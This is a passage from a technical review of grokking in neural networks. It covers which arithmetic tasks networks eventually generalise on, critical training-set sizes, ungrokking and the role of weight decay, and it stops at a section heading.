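where $z$ is the list of nuisance features and $w$ their weights. The core coefficient $\theta$ equals $\varepsilon uv$, the strength of the core feature times two trainable weights. Training fits the nuisance weights quickly. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, they can match nearly all the training labels by chance correlations alone. The core coefficient grows slowly because its input is so weak and because each of its two weights learns in proportion to the other. As it grows, the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to $1 - \theta$.

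Test accuracy depends on the core coefficient relative to the size of the nuisance weights. The model's formulas give roughly these values for 400 training examples without weight decay:

| Core coefficient $\theta$ | Test accuracy, 360 nuisance features | Test accuracy, 395 nuisance features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.90 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 98% |

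The accuracies in the second column are lower because fitting the labels requires very large nuisance weights when there are almost as many nuisance features as examples. The network can then have learned nine-tenths of the core feature and still make many mistakes. So even in a model this simple, learning the right feature and generalising are separate events.

This model discovers nothing during training, because the core feature is already an input. If the two core weights start with equal, non-zero values, $\theta$ is positive from the first step. Deleting the nuisance weights at that point would give 100% test accuracy, so the generalising solution is already sufficient as measured by accuracy. The whole delay is the time that solution takes to become dominant.

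Gning and Dohmatob prove when the model groks, for large training sets and a demanding accuracy target. Whether weight decay counts as strong or weak depends on the strength of the core feature and on that target.

| Number of nuisance features | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the number of examples | None or weak | Grokking |
| Clearly below the number of examples | Strong | The core coefficient stops growing too early, and test accuracy never reaches the target |
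| Just below the number of examples | None or weak | Grokking, with an additional delay after the network has learned most of the core feature |
| Just below the number of examples | Strong | The network learns the core feature almost completely but never reaches the target |

If nuisance features outnumber examples, the network can use them to fit every label exactly. No error then remains to train the core feature, so test accuracy stays near chance.

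Weight decay lengthens the delay here, whereas it shortens the delay in modular addition, and too much of it prevents generalisation. With 360 nuisance features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the core coefficient reaches 0.9 with a weight decay of 0.0001 but falls to zero with 0.001. The core input is so weak that using it requires large weights. For $\theta = 1$, the two core weights must both be 10, so their squares sum to 200, compared with about 9 for the nuisance weights that fit the labels.

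The generalising solution is thus far less efficient than the memorising one, yet the network still groks. This is a counterexample to the idea that grokking always needs an efficiency advantage, one of the three ingredients in Varma and colleagues' theory. Here the training loss favours the core feature, which can reduce the squared error to zero. The nuisance features cannot, although they can give nearly every training answer the correct sign. Varma and colleagues' theory may still be right about the cases it addresses, where both solutions fit the training data.

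Gning and Dohmatob deliberately left feature discovery out of their model. Sparse parity inspired the model, but in that task the network first has to find out which digits matter. They name studying this discovery as the natural next step.

### Different phenomena with the same curve?

Someone who believes that networks grok because they find the pattern late could object that these simple models show a different phenomenon with similar accuracy curves. This objection has considerable merit. Weight decay speeds up grokking in modular addition but slows it down in the planted-feature model. In the linear student, the length of the delay depends on an arbitrary threshold, and test accuracy rises gradually. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues avoid accuracy curves for tasks with numerical answers because the choice of measure can distort the curves.

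The case for a common explanation is that all these models can fit the training data quickly, while their test accuracy depends on a slower process. That process can be learning the weights in neglected directions, strengthening an existing feature, or forming a new one. Kumar and colleagues' output constant controls the delay on digits, modular addition and their own quadratic task, which suggests that at least these three tasks share more than similar learning curves. But models can share this pattern of fast and slow learning and still differ in the slow process, which only sometimes involves a discovery.

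The reply therefore defends the findings on $S_5$, where measurements inside the network showed the useful block growing late. It does not support inferring a late discovery from a late rise in test accuracy, because the simple models produce the same rise without one. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by removing the memorised part of the output early in the delay and seeing what is left. In the planted-feature model, a perfect classifier remains. In Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task, removing the misleading linear part leaves a network that does not yet favour the right direction. Modular addition is between the two, since its circuit already works but is still improving, and $S_5$ is closer to the quadratic task.

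## Which tasks grok, and which stay memorised?

To test how the task affects whether a network groks, Power and colleagues trained the same small transformer, with the same settings, on tables for about a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97 and the rest on $S_5$. They trained for up to 100,000 steps, varied the share of each table in the training set, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

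| Operation modulo 97 | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| $x+y$, $xy$, $x^2+y^2$, $x^2+xy+y^2$ | Generalised, tending to need less data |
| $x-y$, $x/y$, $x^2+xy+y^2+x$ | Generalised, tending to need more data |
| $x/y$ if $y$ is odd, otherwise $x-y$ | Generalised |
| $x^3+xy^2+y$ | Did not generalise, even with 95% of the table |

The operations in the first row are symmetric: swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged. Power and colleagues suggest that a transformer learns such operations easily because it can ignore the order of its inputs. Ignoring the order also lets it fill in part of the table without any arithmetic. If the training set contains 30% of the table, then for about 30% of the blanks it also contains the same pair in the opposite order. Varma and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of memorisation, one of which gives the same answer to $a+b$ and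 $b+a$. So on a symmetric task, test accuracy somewhat above chance is not yet evidence that the network has learned the rule.

The third row mixes two operations, so the network has to treat $x$ differently depending on $y$. It still generalised, so generalisation does not require a task to be a single algebraic operation.

The failure in the last row is surprising, because the formula is short and a training share of 95% leaves only about 470 blanks. Changing the sign of both numbers also changes the sign of the answer. For example, 1 and 2 give 7, while 96 and 95 (which are −1 and −2 modulo 97) give 90, or −7. With 95% of the table visible, this rule alone would fill in about 95% of the blanks. But Power and colleagues report that the networks had effectively just memorised the training set. To use the rule, a network would have to learn from examples which symbols are each other's negatives,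 whereas ignoring the order of the inputs requires no information about the symbols.

Varma and colleagues studied nine more tasks in modular arithmetic and on symmetric groups such as $S_5$. They trained networks on the whole table until every answer was right, then continued for 100,000 steps on only part of it. In many cases, accuracy on the removed questions fell below 100%, often almost to zero, so memorising and generalising also compete in tasks other than modular addition. These runs are weaker evidence about which tasks grok, because a network trained on the whole table may learn a solution that it would not have found from a random start with less data.

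### A proposed boundary for polynomials

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, sorted modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that need a lot of data and training, and those that the networks tried so far do not learn at all. He left open how to define the difference. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, proposed an answer. They conjecture that a network can generalise perfectly if the task has the form

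$$h(g_1(x)+g_2(y)) \bmod p$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ each relabel one input, and $h$ relabels the sum. The network then only needs to learn three lookup tables and modular addition. Multiplication of nonzero numbers fits this form because they are all powers of a suitable base. For example, modulo 7, $2 \equiv 3^2$ and $6 \equiv 3^3$, so their product is $3^5 \equiv 5$.

To test the conjecture, Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on polynomials of this form, and on slightly changed polynomials that no longer had it. Each network was trained on half of the table and fitted that half perfectly.

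| Polynomial | Test accuracy, modulo 97 | Test accuracy, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| $(4x+y^2)^3$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(4x+y^2)^3+xy$ | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| $(2x+3y)^4$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(2x+3y)^4-x^2$ | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| $(5x^3+2y^4)^2$ | 100% | 100% |
| $(5x^3+2y^4)^2-y$ | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The exception, 72.32%, probably arose because the network learned a partial regularity without finding the full rule. In the last polynomial, $x$ appears only as $x^3$, and modulo 97 the non-zero numbers fall into groups of three with the same cube. For instance, 1, 35 and 61 all have the cube 1, so their rows in the table are identical. A blank cell in such a row shares its answer with two other cells, and with half of the table visible, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 75%. A network that learned only which rows are identical would score about 74%. Modulo 23, all cubes are different, so no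 rows repeat, and accuracy was at chance level.

The paired comparisons are good evidence that the form matters, but Power and colleagues' transformer also learned two tasks that don't have it, the mixed operation and the polynomial $x^2+xy+y^2$. In a task of this form that produces all 97 answers, $h$ must give a different answer for each possible sum. The value of $y$ only shifts the sum, so two columns that agree in one row must agree in every row. In the mixed operation, the column for $y=2$ contains $x-2$ and the column for $y=3$ contains $x/3$. Both give 1 for $x=3$, but for $x=6$ they give 4 and 2. The polynomial fails the same test. Doshi and colleagues extend their conjecture to transformers, which is safe if it means that transformers can learn tasks of this form, but not if it means that they can learn only those tasks.

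### Why memorisation comes first

On all these tasks, the network goes through a first phase in which it memorises the training data, and many other kinds of model do the same. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that grokking on modular arithmetic also occurs in simpler networks without attention, and even in non-neural models that do not use gradient training. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the first phase in neural networks to a symmetry.

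The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its starting weights are random. Shuffling the names of the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers therefore doesn't change how training goes on average. This means the addition table is as hard to learn as any version of it shuffled in this way.

This is a serious obstacle for lazy training, in which the network's features barely change. A lazily trained network behaves like a kernel method. It answers a new question by combining the training examples according to a fixed measure of their similarity to it. Because the names are interchangeable, the similarity between two questions in a very wide network can depend only on whether they share their first number or their second. So 60 + 50 is as similar to 3 + 88 as it is to 61 + 49, even though only 61 + 49 has the same answer.

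The main clue left is elimination. Each answer appears once in every row and column of the addition table, so if 13 already appears elsewhere in row 60, it cannot be the answer to another question in that row. If the training set contains a share $f$ of the table, a wrong answer escapes elimination by both its row and its column with probability $(1-f)^2$. For modulus 113, that leaves the following numbers of wrong answers per question:

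| Share of the table in the training set | Wrong answers not eliminated, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 90% | 1 |

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. When the training set covers less than some constant share of the table, no kernel method with this symmetry can, on average, get its squared error below half that of a model that always outputs zero. They also prove that a wide enough two-layer network can fit the training set while still in lazy training, so it can memorise before it learns any features that would let it generalise. Once the network leaves lazy training, the limit no longer applies. Networks that fit the data with suitably small weights can generalise from a share of the table that shrinks as the modulus grows.

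In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, the network's similarity measure hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it, but also slowed training. The proof concerns squared error, and they leave open whether a similar limit holds for accuracy. A network with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score.

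The symmetry comes from using abstract symbols, not from addition. A table for $x^3+xy^2+y$, or one filled with random answers, has it too. So the argument explains why networks memorise such tables first, but not which tables they later learn. The argument also fits the lack of a delay when the inputs carry useful information, as with Xu and colleagues' sines and cosines, or with ordinary training on images of digits, where similar images often show the same digit.

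### Tasks that show a phase change

In 2022, Nanda proposed a way to find tasks that grok. If a task shows a phase change (a plateau followed by a sudden fall in loss) when data is plentiful, it will grok when you train on limited data with weight decay.

He reasoned that weight decay favours the general solution only above a certain amount of data. Just above that amount, the network still memorises first because the general solution has to get through its plateau. With much more data, the network can't memorise quickly enough to do well, and its training and test losses fall together.

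Nanda tested this on four tasks, each with a small transformer:

| Task | What the network does | Phase change with ample data |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Adds two numbers modulo 113 | Yes, with 95% of the table |
| Five-digit addition | Writes the sum of two numbers digit by digit | Yes, separately for each of the six digits of the answer |
| Repeated subsequences | Continues a stretch of random tokens that appeared earlier | Yes |
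| Finding the maximum | Outputs the largest number in a list | Yes, separately for each of the ten possible answers |

All four grokked when he added weight decay and limited the data. Five-digit addition is the most informative of the new cases because the network grokked with only 700 examples out of about ten billion possible questions. In earlier work, networks had trained on a large share of a small table, so they might have been filling gaps between nearby examples. That is hardly possible when the training set contains fewer than one in ten million of the possible questions.

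To use the proposal as a forecast, someone first has to train a network on ample data, and by then they already know that the network can learn the task. The proposal can still usefully predict that the network will show a delay with less data, but it does not help with the tasks that seem to stay memorised. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, the largest possible training set is the whole table of 9,409 questions. Power and colleagues trained on 95% of it and saw no generalisation, which could mean that there is no phase change or that it comes after step 100,000.

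Nanda explains phase changes as the result of circuits whose parts are useful only together, which might allow an earlier forecast. For example, a network completing repeated subsequences should continue 4 9 2 7 5 9 2 with 7. One attention head can record which token came before each position, and another can use that record to find what followed the earlier 2. Because the tokens are random, neither head improves the prediction without the other. In principle, one could check whether a new task's solution needs such parts.

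It is hard to identify solutions that don't have several parts. Nanda designed the maximum task so that exactly one number in each list is 10 or more, and the network only has to find that number and repeat it. One attention layer is enough for this, but the task still showed phase changes. Even a single attention head has to learn both where to look and what to copy, so almost any solution in a transformer has several parts. Having several parts therefore cannot be what separates the tasks that grok from those that don't.

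The four successes also come from a lenient test. Nanda searched by hand for the amount of data at which each task grokked. The proposal justifies this search, but it makes a failure hard to recognise, because when a task shows no delay at one dataset size, another size can always be tried. A stricter test would also check that tasks without a phase change do not grok. The proposal would probably fail that test on Levi and colleagues' linear model, which groks even though its loss falls smoothly. The delays that Liu and colleagues produced with large starting weights are also worth checking, though they were weaker than those on algorithmic tasks.

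### Judging a task before training

A network cannot generalise if there is no rule to find. If the answers in a table are random, those in the training set contain no information about the rest, so expected test accuracy stays at chance however long training lasts. Varma and colleagues could therefore use networks trained on random answers as examples of pure memorisation.

When a rule exists, there must also be enough training data to determine it, but this usually takes far fewer examples than networks need. In the sparse-parity task with 19,600 possible sets of digits, each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so checking every set against 20 examples would probably leave only the right one.

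A similar count for $x^3+xy^2+y$ shows that a lack of data is unlikely to explain the failure. A polynomial of degree three or less in two variables has ten coefficients, so ten well-chosen cells would determine it for someone who knew which symbol stood for which number. Matching 97 unknown symbols to their numbers takes about 505 bits of information, and each answer supplies at most 6.6 bits, so at least 77 answers are needed. The training set contained more than 8,900. The difficulty is probably in finding the rule, which these counts don't measure.

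Next, the network must be able to carry out the rule. Jeong and colleagues found accuracy ceilings on group tasks when the network's embeddings lacked the necessary information. For polynomials, Doshi and colleagues built a network that can carry out the rule, setting its weights by hand so that one part multiplied the right powers of $x$ and $y$ for each term and another part added the terms. It was 100% accurate on polynomials such as $2x^4y+x^2y^2+3xy^3$ modulo 97, which, they say, standard networks do not learn from training. But it has more layers than the two-layer networks they trained, so it doesn't show that those could have used the same method. Transformers and deeper networks have also failed on such tasks, so a lack of layers alone is a less likely explanation.

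Finally, training needs a gradient that gives the network information about the rule. Test accuracy stays near chance for a long time on both sparse parity and random answers. In sparse parity, though, Barak and colleagues found that the gradient carries some information about the relevant digits from the start. With random answers, the gradient can only help the network store the examples.

A weak early signal could also explain why polynomials with several terms are hard to learn. The training labels give only the final sum, so the network gets no direct feedback on the separate products, and a correct product is of little use until the network can add it to the others. Doshi and colleagues suggest training separate networks on multiplication and addition and then combining them, which would provide that feedback. The weak-signal explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not measure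 the early gradient on the polynomials that failed. It also requires a threshold below which the signal is too weak for learning, because networks do learn modular addition, which also needs several parts that work together.

Only the first three of these conditions can be checked without looking at training, and $x^3+xy^2+y$ seems to meet the first two easily. We don't know whether it meets the third in a network of the size that Power and colleagues used. The best available guide to whether a new table will grok is therefore still its resemblance to tasks that networks have learned, such as those that reduce to addition after relabelling.

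### Never, or not within the budget?

Most of the failures above come from runs of limited length, and some networks generalise extremely late. Varma and colleagues describe a modular-addition run with 1,532 training examples, or 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for another 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100%. Each epoch was a single step, so Power and colleagues' usual limit of 100,000 steps would have ended this run long before its first improvement. Varma and colleagues chose the run as an extreme example, but they guess that many of their runs that had not generalised would have done so, at least partly, with more training.

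The settings can matter as much as the time limit. Power and colleagues tuned their settings on modular addition and $S_5$, both of which generalised, and then used them for the other operations. They found that generalisation required a learning rate within a fairly narrow range, spanning about a factor of ten. The range that works for addition may not work for $x^3+xy^2+y$.

A network will never generalise if the information it needs is missing, as it is with random answers or embeddings that do not distinguish the inputs. Neither more training nor a better optimiser can supply that information. Mohamadi and colleagues' limit also holds for any training time, but only for squared error and while the network stays in lazy training. Networks can leave lazy training, so the limit does not show that any table will stay memorised.

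The failures on polynomials support a narrower claim. Doshi and colleagues' comparisons are stronger evidence than an isolated failure because the same settings worked for almost identical polynomials, and they report that changing the settings did not alter the overall result. But they trained on only half of the table and do not say how long these runs lasted. Power and colleagues' networks failed on $x^3+xy^2+y$ even with training shares up to 95%. Networks usually generalise sooner with more data, so a failure at 95% is stronger evidence than one at 30%, although the runs were still limited to 100,000 steps.

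Longer runs could overturn these results but could not prove that a network will never generalise. Flat accuracy is also weak evidence that a network has stopped making progress, because networks trained on sparse parity made progress while their accuracy stayed flat. Measuring whether any part of the rule is forming inside the network would be more informative. For polynomials outside the proposed form, the hand-built networks suggest what to look for, such as separate representations of each product.

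## How much training data does a task need before it groks?

Even on a task that networks can learn, a run may stay memorised because its training set is too small. In Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay favours whichever solution produces a large logit with the least weight, and this implies a minimum training set size. Suppose we add one example to the training set. If the network already predicts it correctly, nothing has to change. Otherwise, the training loss jumps, and the network needs extra weight to store the new answer. A general rule predicts every new example correctly, so the weight it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. A memorising solution gets nearly every new example wrong, so it needs more weight as the training set grows, and eventually more than the general rule.

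In a hypothetical example, answering every training question with a logit of 10 takes weights whose squares sum to 600 for the general rule, and to 0.5 per training example for the memorising solution. The two sums are equal at 1,200 examples, and beyond that the general rule has the smaller one.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
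| 400 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 800 | 400 | 600 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | Equal |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 | General rule |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 600 | General rule |

The critical dataset size is 600/0.5 = 1,200 examples, where the rule and memorisation are equally efficient. Training favours the rule above this size and memorisation below it, even in a network that has already learned the rule.

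Making weight decay ten times stronger multiplies the penalty on the rule and the penalty on memorising by ten, so they are still equal at the same dataset size. Varma and his co-authors therefore predict that this critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. But weaker weight decay also lets the logits settle at higher values, so the prediction holds only if higher logits increase both penalties by the same factor. If raising the logit from 10 to 20 doubled the penalty on the rule but tripled the penalty on memorising, the critical size would fall from 1,200 examples to 800.

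### Measuring the two costs

To measure how large the weights need to be for memorisation and for generalisation, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind of solution. For memorisation, they trained on random answers. For generalisation, they trained on large parts of the table for addition modulo 113 and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves that the rotation method uses. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, then compared the weight sizes of networks with similar correct logits. Without this matching, a network could seem to need only small weights just because its logits were small.

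The results agreed with the theory. To produce a given logit, memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to store, while generalising networks needed the same weights at every dataset size. But the size of the weights varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some generalising ones. This may be because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others, in which case each run would have its own critical dataset size.

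A measurement in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* seems to conflict with this. When networks had just memorised their training data, their squared weights summed to 5,366 for modulus 53 and 4,653 for modulus 89, although the larger table has more answers to store. But this comparison does not hold the logits fixed. A network can reach 100% training accuracy with small logits, so the total weight at that moment doesn't show how efficient memorisation is.

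### Taking data away from a network that has grokked

If the theory is right, a network should lose a rule it has already learned when memorising becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They tested for it on addition modulo 113, as on nine other tasks, by training first on the whole table and then on only part of it. One set of runs used seven dataset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy collapsed when there were few enough examples and fell only partway at intermediate sizes.

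Ungrokking differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while training on new material. Here the experimenters only removed examples from the training data. When they repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay, the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided, as predicted. The curves also almost coincided for most of the other tasks on which they tested ungrokking.

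Ungrokking is important evidence because these networks had already found the generalising solution. If networks kept memorising only because that solution is hard to reach, we would not expect a network that had reached it to lose it.

Test accuracy changed sharply as the dataset grew, but the ratio of the generalising circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's logit rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy changes mainly in the narrow range where the two logits are similar in size.

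### Partial generalisation near the threshold

When both solutions have the same penalty, training could settle on one of them or on a mixture, depending on how the penalty grows with the logit. In the lookup-table simulation, the penalty grows as the logit to the power 5/3. Suppose the two tables are equally efficient and must supply a total logit of 9. An equal split has a penalty of about 24.5, compared with 38.9 if one table supplies everything, so a mixture is best. If the penalty grew as the square root of the logit, it would be 4.2 for the split and 3.0 for a single table, so one solution would take over completely.

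A mixture of the two solutions should produce a late rise to middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes. The sizes ranged from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or about 12% to 16% of the 12,769 possible questions. This was slightly above their estimate of the critical size, because runs at the estimate itself would have taken too long. They hoped that the two solutions would be evenly matched by chance in a few runs.

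At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six may also have been unfinished. The run with 1,532 examples described earlier was one of those late generalisers, and its total weight size dropped suddenly when its test accuracy finally rose to 100%. Varma and his co-authors suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit. If so, a network trained on close to the threshold amount of data can find a partly successful solution first and a better one much later.

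The amount of data needed also depends on the network's starting weights. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that started with the rule already learned kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. They also ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the latter had not reached the best solution available. For these reasons, the paper calls the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

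### Enough data but not enough time

Above the critical dataset size, training favours the general rule but may take very long to reach it. On $S_5$, Power and colleagues found that with about 25% to 30% of the table in the training set, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. The time to memorise stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

To see how quickly this adds up, suppose that a network needs 10,000 steps with 30% of the table and that the same growth continues at smaller sizes:

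| Share of the table in the training set | Steps if each point adds 40% | Steps if each point adds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 54,000 | 76,000 |
| 20% | 290,000 | 580,000 |
| 15% | 1.6 million | 4.4 million |

The real growth is probably steeper, since Varma and colleagues describe it as faster than exponential. A model trained on 15% of the table could therefore appear permanently stuck at memorisation in any experiment of ordinary length, even though the general rule is more efficient.

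This also helps explain why weight decay sometimes seems to change how much data a network needs. On $S_5$, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the required data compared with most other changes to training, but they stopped those runs after 100,000 steps. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) found that the grokking delay on modular addition was almost inversely proportional to weight decay. Stronger weight decay can therefore let more runs grok within a time limit without changing which solution training leads to. Ungrokking largely avoids this problem because it starts with a network that has already learned the rule.

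Varma and his co-authors list the delay's rapid growth as unexplained. Part of the reason may be that the rule's advantage shrinks near the crossing. In the invented example, switching to the rule reduces the squared weight by 1,400 units with 4,000 examples but by only 50 with 1,300. This can't be the whole explanation, because the delay already grows quickly at dataset sizes well above their estimate of the critical size.

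### A threshold without a memorising rival

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, instead derive a threshold from the network's embeddings. In their account, a training set is too small when it doesn't determine how the network should arrange them.

Their simplest network adds the embeddings of its two input numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. The task is ordinary addition. If two training questions have the same answer, and the decoder gives different answers for different sums of embeddings, then those two sums must be equal. For example, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 give

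$$E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$$

where $E_k$ is the embedding of $k$. The embedding of 1 must therefore lie halfway between those of 0 and 2. The questions 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 likewise put 2 halfway between 1 and 3. Together, the two equations force the numbers 0 to 3 into even spacing along a line. With only the first equation, 3 could be anywhere.

The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different addition questions, counting $a+b$ and $b+a$ as one. The theory predicts that a random training set is likely to determine the whole line once it contains about 40% of them, or 22 questions. The embeddings in trained networks also began to form the right structure at about this share.

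The theory also predicts a longer delay when there is less data. Irregularities in the spacing decay over time, and the slowest one to decay determines how long the delay lasts. If it decays at rate $\lambda$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, it shrinks to about a third of its size in $1/(\lambda\eta)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, that takes 10,000 steps if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 100,000 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. Below the data threshold, $\lambda$ is usually zero, so the spacing never becomes even. Above it, $\lambda$ tends to rise with the amount of data. Trained networks showed the same trend, although the predicted times were only roughly right.

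So Liu and colleagues can explain a growing delay without competition from memorisation. But their theory doesn't explain ungrokking. Evenly spaced embeddings that satisfy all the equations from a large training set also satisfy those from any part of it, so removing examples doesn't push the network to change them. The simple network also has addition built in, which leaves it fewer ways to memorise than a transformer. Both theories could be partly right, in which case the data may have to both determine the rule and make it more efficient than memorising.

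### How sharp is the threshold?

A sharp transition can look gradual in a finite system, so physicists compare systems of different sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), using the modulus as the size. They measured how strongly each network's internal activity was concentrated in its five most active directions. They then used the variation in this measure across 50 random seeds to compute a ratio that should be the same for every modulus at a shared threshold.

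For 13 moduli, the curves of this ratio crossed near a training share of 39%. For six moduli from 149 to 397, tested at more closely spaced shares, they crossed near 42%, with less scatter. The largest fluctuations between seeds also grew with the modulus, whereas they would level off under the smooth alternative that Bi and colleagues tested. This is good evidence of a sharp change under these training conditions, although the type of transition remains unclear. But every run stopped at 40,000 steps, so the boundary may separate fast runs from slow ones rather than one favoured solution from the other. Longer runs would show whether the boundary moves.

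Another claimed threshold does seem to depend on how long the models were trained. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw no grokking on modular addition or subtraction with 25% of the table or less, and describe generalisation below this point as impossible. But they trained for only up to 30,000 iterations at 20%, while Varma and colleagues' run with 12% generalised completely after many millions of epochs.

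Singh and colleagues got a network to generalise from 20% of the data by distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output probabilities. The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student was learning arithmetic modulo 107. This doesn't contradict the efficiency theory, because the teacher's outputs contain information that the ordinary training answers lack. But it does show that a task can be learned from fewer examples than ordinary training requires.

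The results for modular addition fall at very different places:

| Experiment | Starting network | Length of training | Share of the table where the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking | Already generalises | Until it settles | About 6% to 8% for 70% accuracy |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | Random | Millions of epochs | Partial generalisation at 12% to 16% |
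| Singh and colleagues | Random | Up to 30,000 iterations | Between 25% and 30% |
| Bi and colleagues | Random | 40,000 steps | About 39% to 42% |

The networks, settings and moduli also differ, so the time limit doesn't account for all of this variation. Changing the modulus alone affects more than the number of examples. Schiffman points out that a larger modulus gives the network more frequencies to use. If one frequency supplies a logit of 10 with a weight of 10, the squared weight is 100, but if ten frequencies each supply 1 with a weight of 1, the squares sum to only 10. A larger modulus can therefore reduce the total squared weight that the general rule needs, while the larger table increases the amount that memorisation needs.

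Both effects would shorten the delay, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that the delay fell from 2,086 steps for modulus 53 to 585 for modulus 127. Schiffman's networks did not grok within 50,000 steps for the smaller moduli 11, 13 and 17. A small table may have too few questions to make memorising hard. In the invented example, the whole table for modulus 31 has 961 questions, fewer than the critical 1,200.

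### Thresholds on film reviews

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the "critical data size" as the smallest training set with which a network both fits the training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. They expect a network to only memorise below this size, grok near it, and generalise without delay well above it.

Their results for addition modulo 113 follow this pattern. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%. At the critical size, the network memorised within 500 steps and generalised after about 3,500. With plenty of data, it generalised after about 500 steps. The delay disappears here because generalisation speeds up, but Song and Ye found that memorisation can also slow down. In their networks, the number of epochs needed to memorise random answers roughly tripled each time the answers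 took up another tenth of the network's estimated storage capacity.

Zhu and colleagues produced grokking on IMDB film reviews by starting with weights ten times the usual size and using weak weight decay. Test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87%. But as they added data, the final accuracy rose gradually, from about 67% when the dataset was smaller than their threshold to about 80%. On Yelp reviews, using a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about 5%. When accuracy changes this gradually, the critical dataset size depends heavily on the test accuracy required. Under Varma and colleagues' theory, a sharp change is expected only if there are no solutions between pure memorisation and the full rule. Film reviews probably allow many such solutions, such as learning which words usually signal praise.

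The effect of network size is also inconsistent. Larger networks needed more data on IMDB, but *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that they needed less on modular addition. The inflated starting weights may contribute to this difference. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside algorithmic tasks is an artifact of such weights, so the IMDB threshold may be a poor guide to ordinary training. All these experiments vary only the number of training examples, but which examples the network receives may matter too.

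### What happens without weight decay?

Without weight decay, nothing explicitly penalizes large weights, so the theory doesn't define a critical dataset size. Networks can still grok, though, and the division run that took Power and colleagues nearly a million steps had no weight decay. Varma and his co-authors suspect that gradient descent itself tends toward efficient solutions. If it does, and this adds to the effect of weight decay, it would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but removing it doesn't always prevent it.

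Kaarel and Dmitry suggest one possible source of this preference in their online discussion, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. A network that starts with small weights reaches small-weight solutions in fewer steps. In the experiments they describe, networks often learned modular addition without weight decay, and some designs with frozen layers did better without it. But most of these networks generalised before training accuracy passed 50%, so they are evidence about which solution training favours, not about the delay.

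Generalisation without weight decay may also be temporary. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay for about 10 million steps first grokked and later lost the ability to generalise. The training set never changed, so ungrokking, which follows the removal of training data, can't explain the loss. A network can therefore lose the rule even when its training set was large enough for it to find the rule.

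## Can early training show whether and when a run will grok?

We can tell from the task, the amount of data and the strength of weight decay which kinds of run tend to grok. A narrower problem is to predict whether a particular network that has just memorised its training set will generalise, and if so, at which step. Jeong and colleagues' formula for initial alignment and Song and Ye's comparison of network sizes use information available before training, whereas the predictors below use signals from the run itself.

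Predicting whether a run will grok and predicting when it will grok need separate tests. To test the first kind of prediction, we need runs that fail as well as runs that succeed. In Sivasankar's main experiments, 179 of 180 runs grokked, so always predicting success would have been right 99% of the time without looking at a network. We can test a prediction of when a run will grok on successful runs alone, but it has to be more accurate than guessing the average grokking step of earlier runs with the same settings.

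### Will this run grok?

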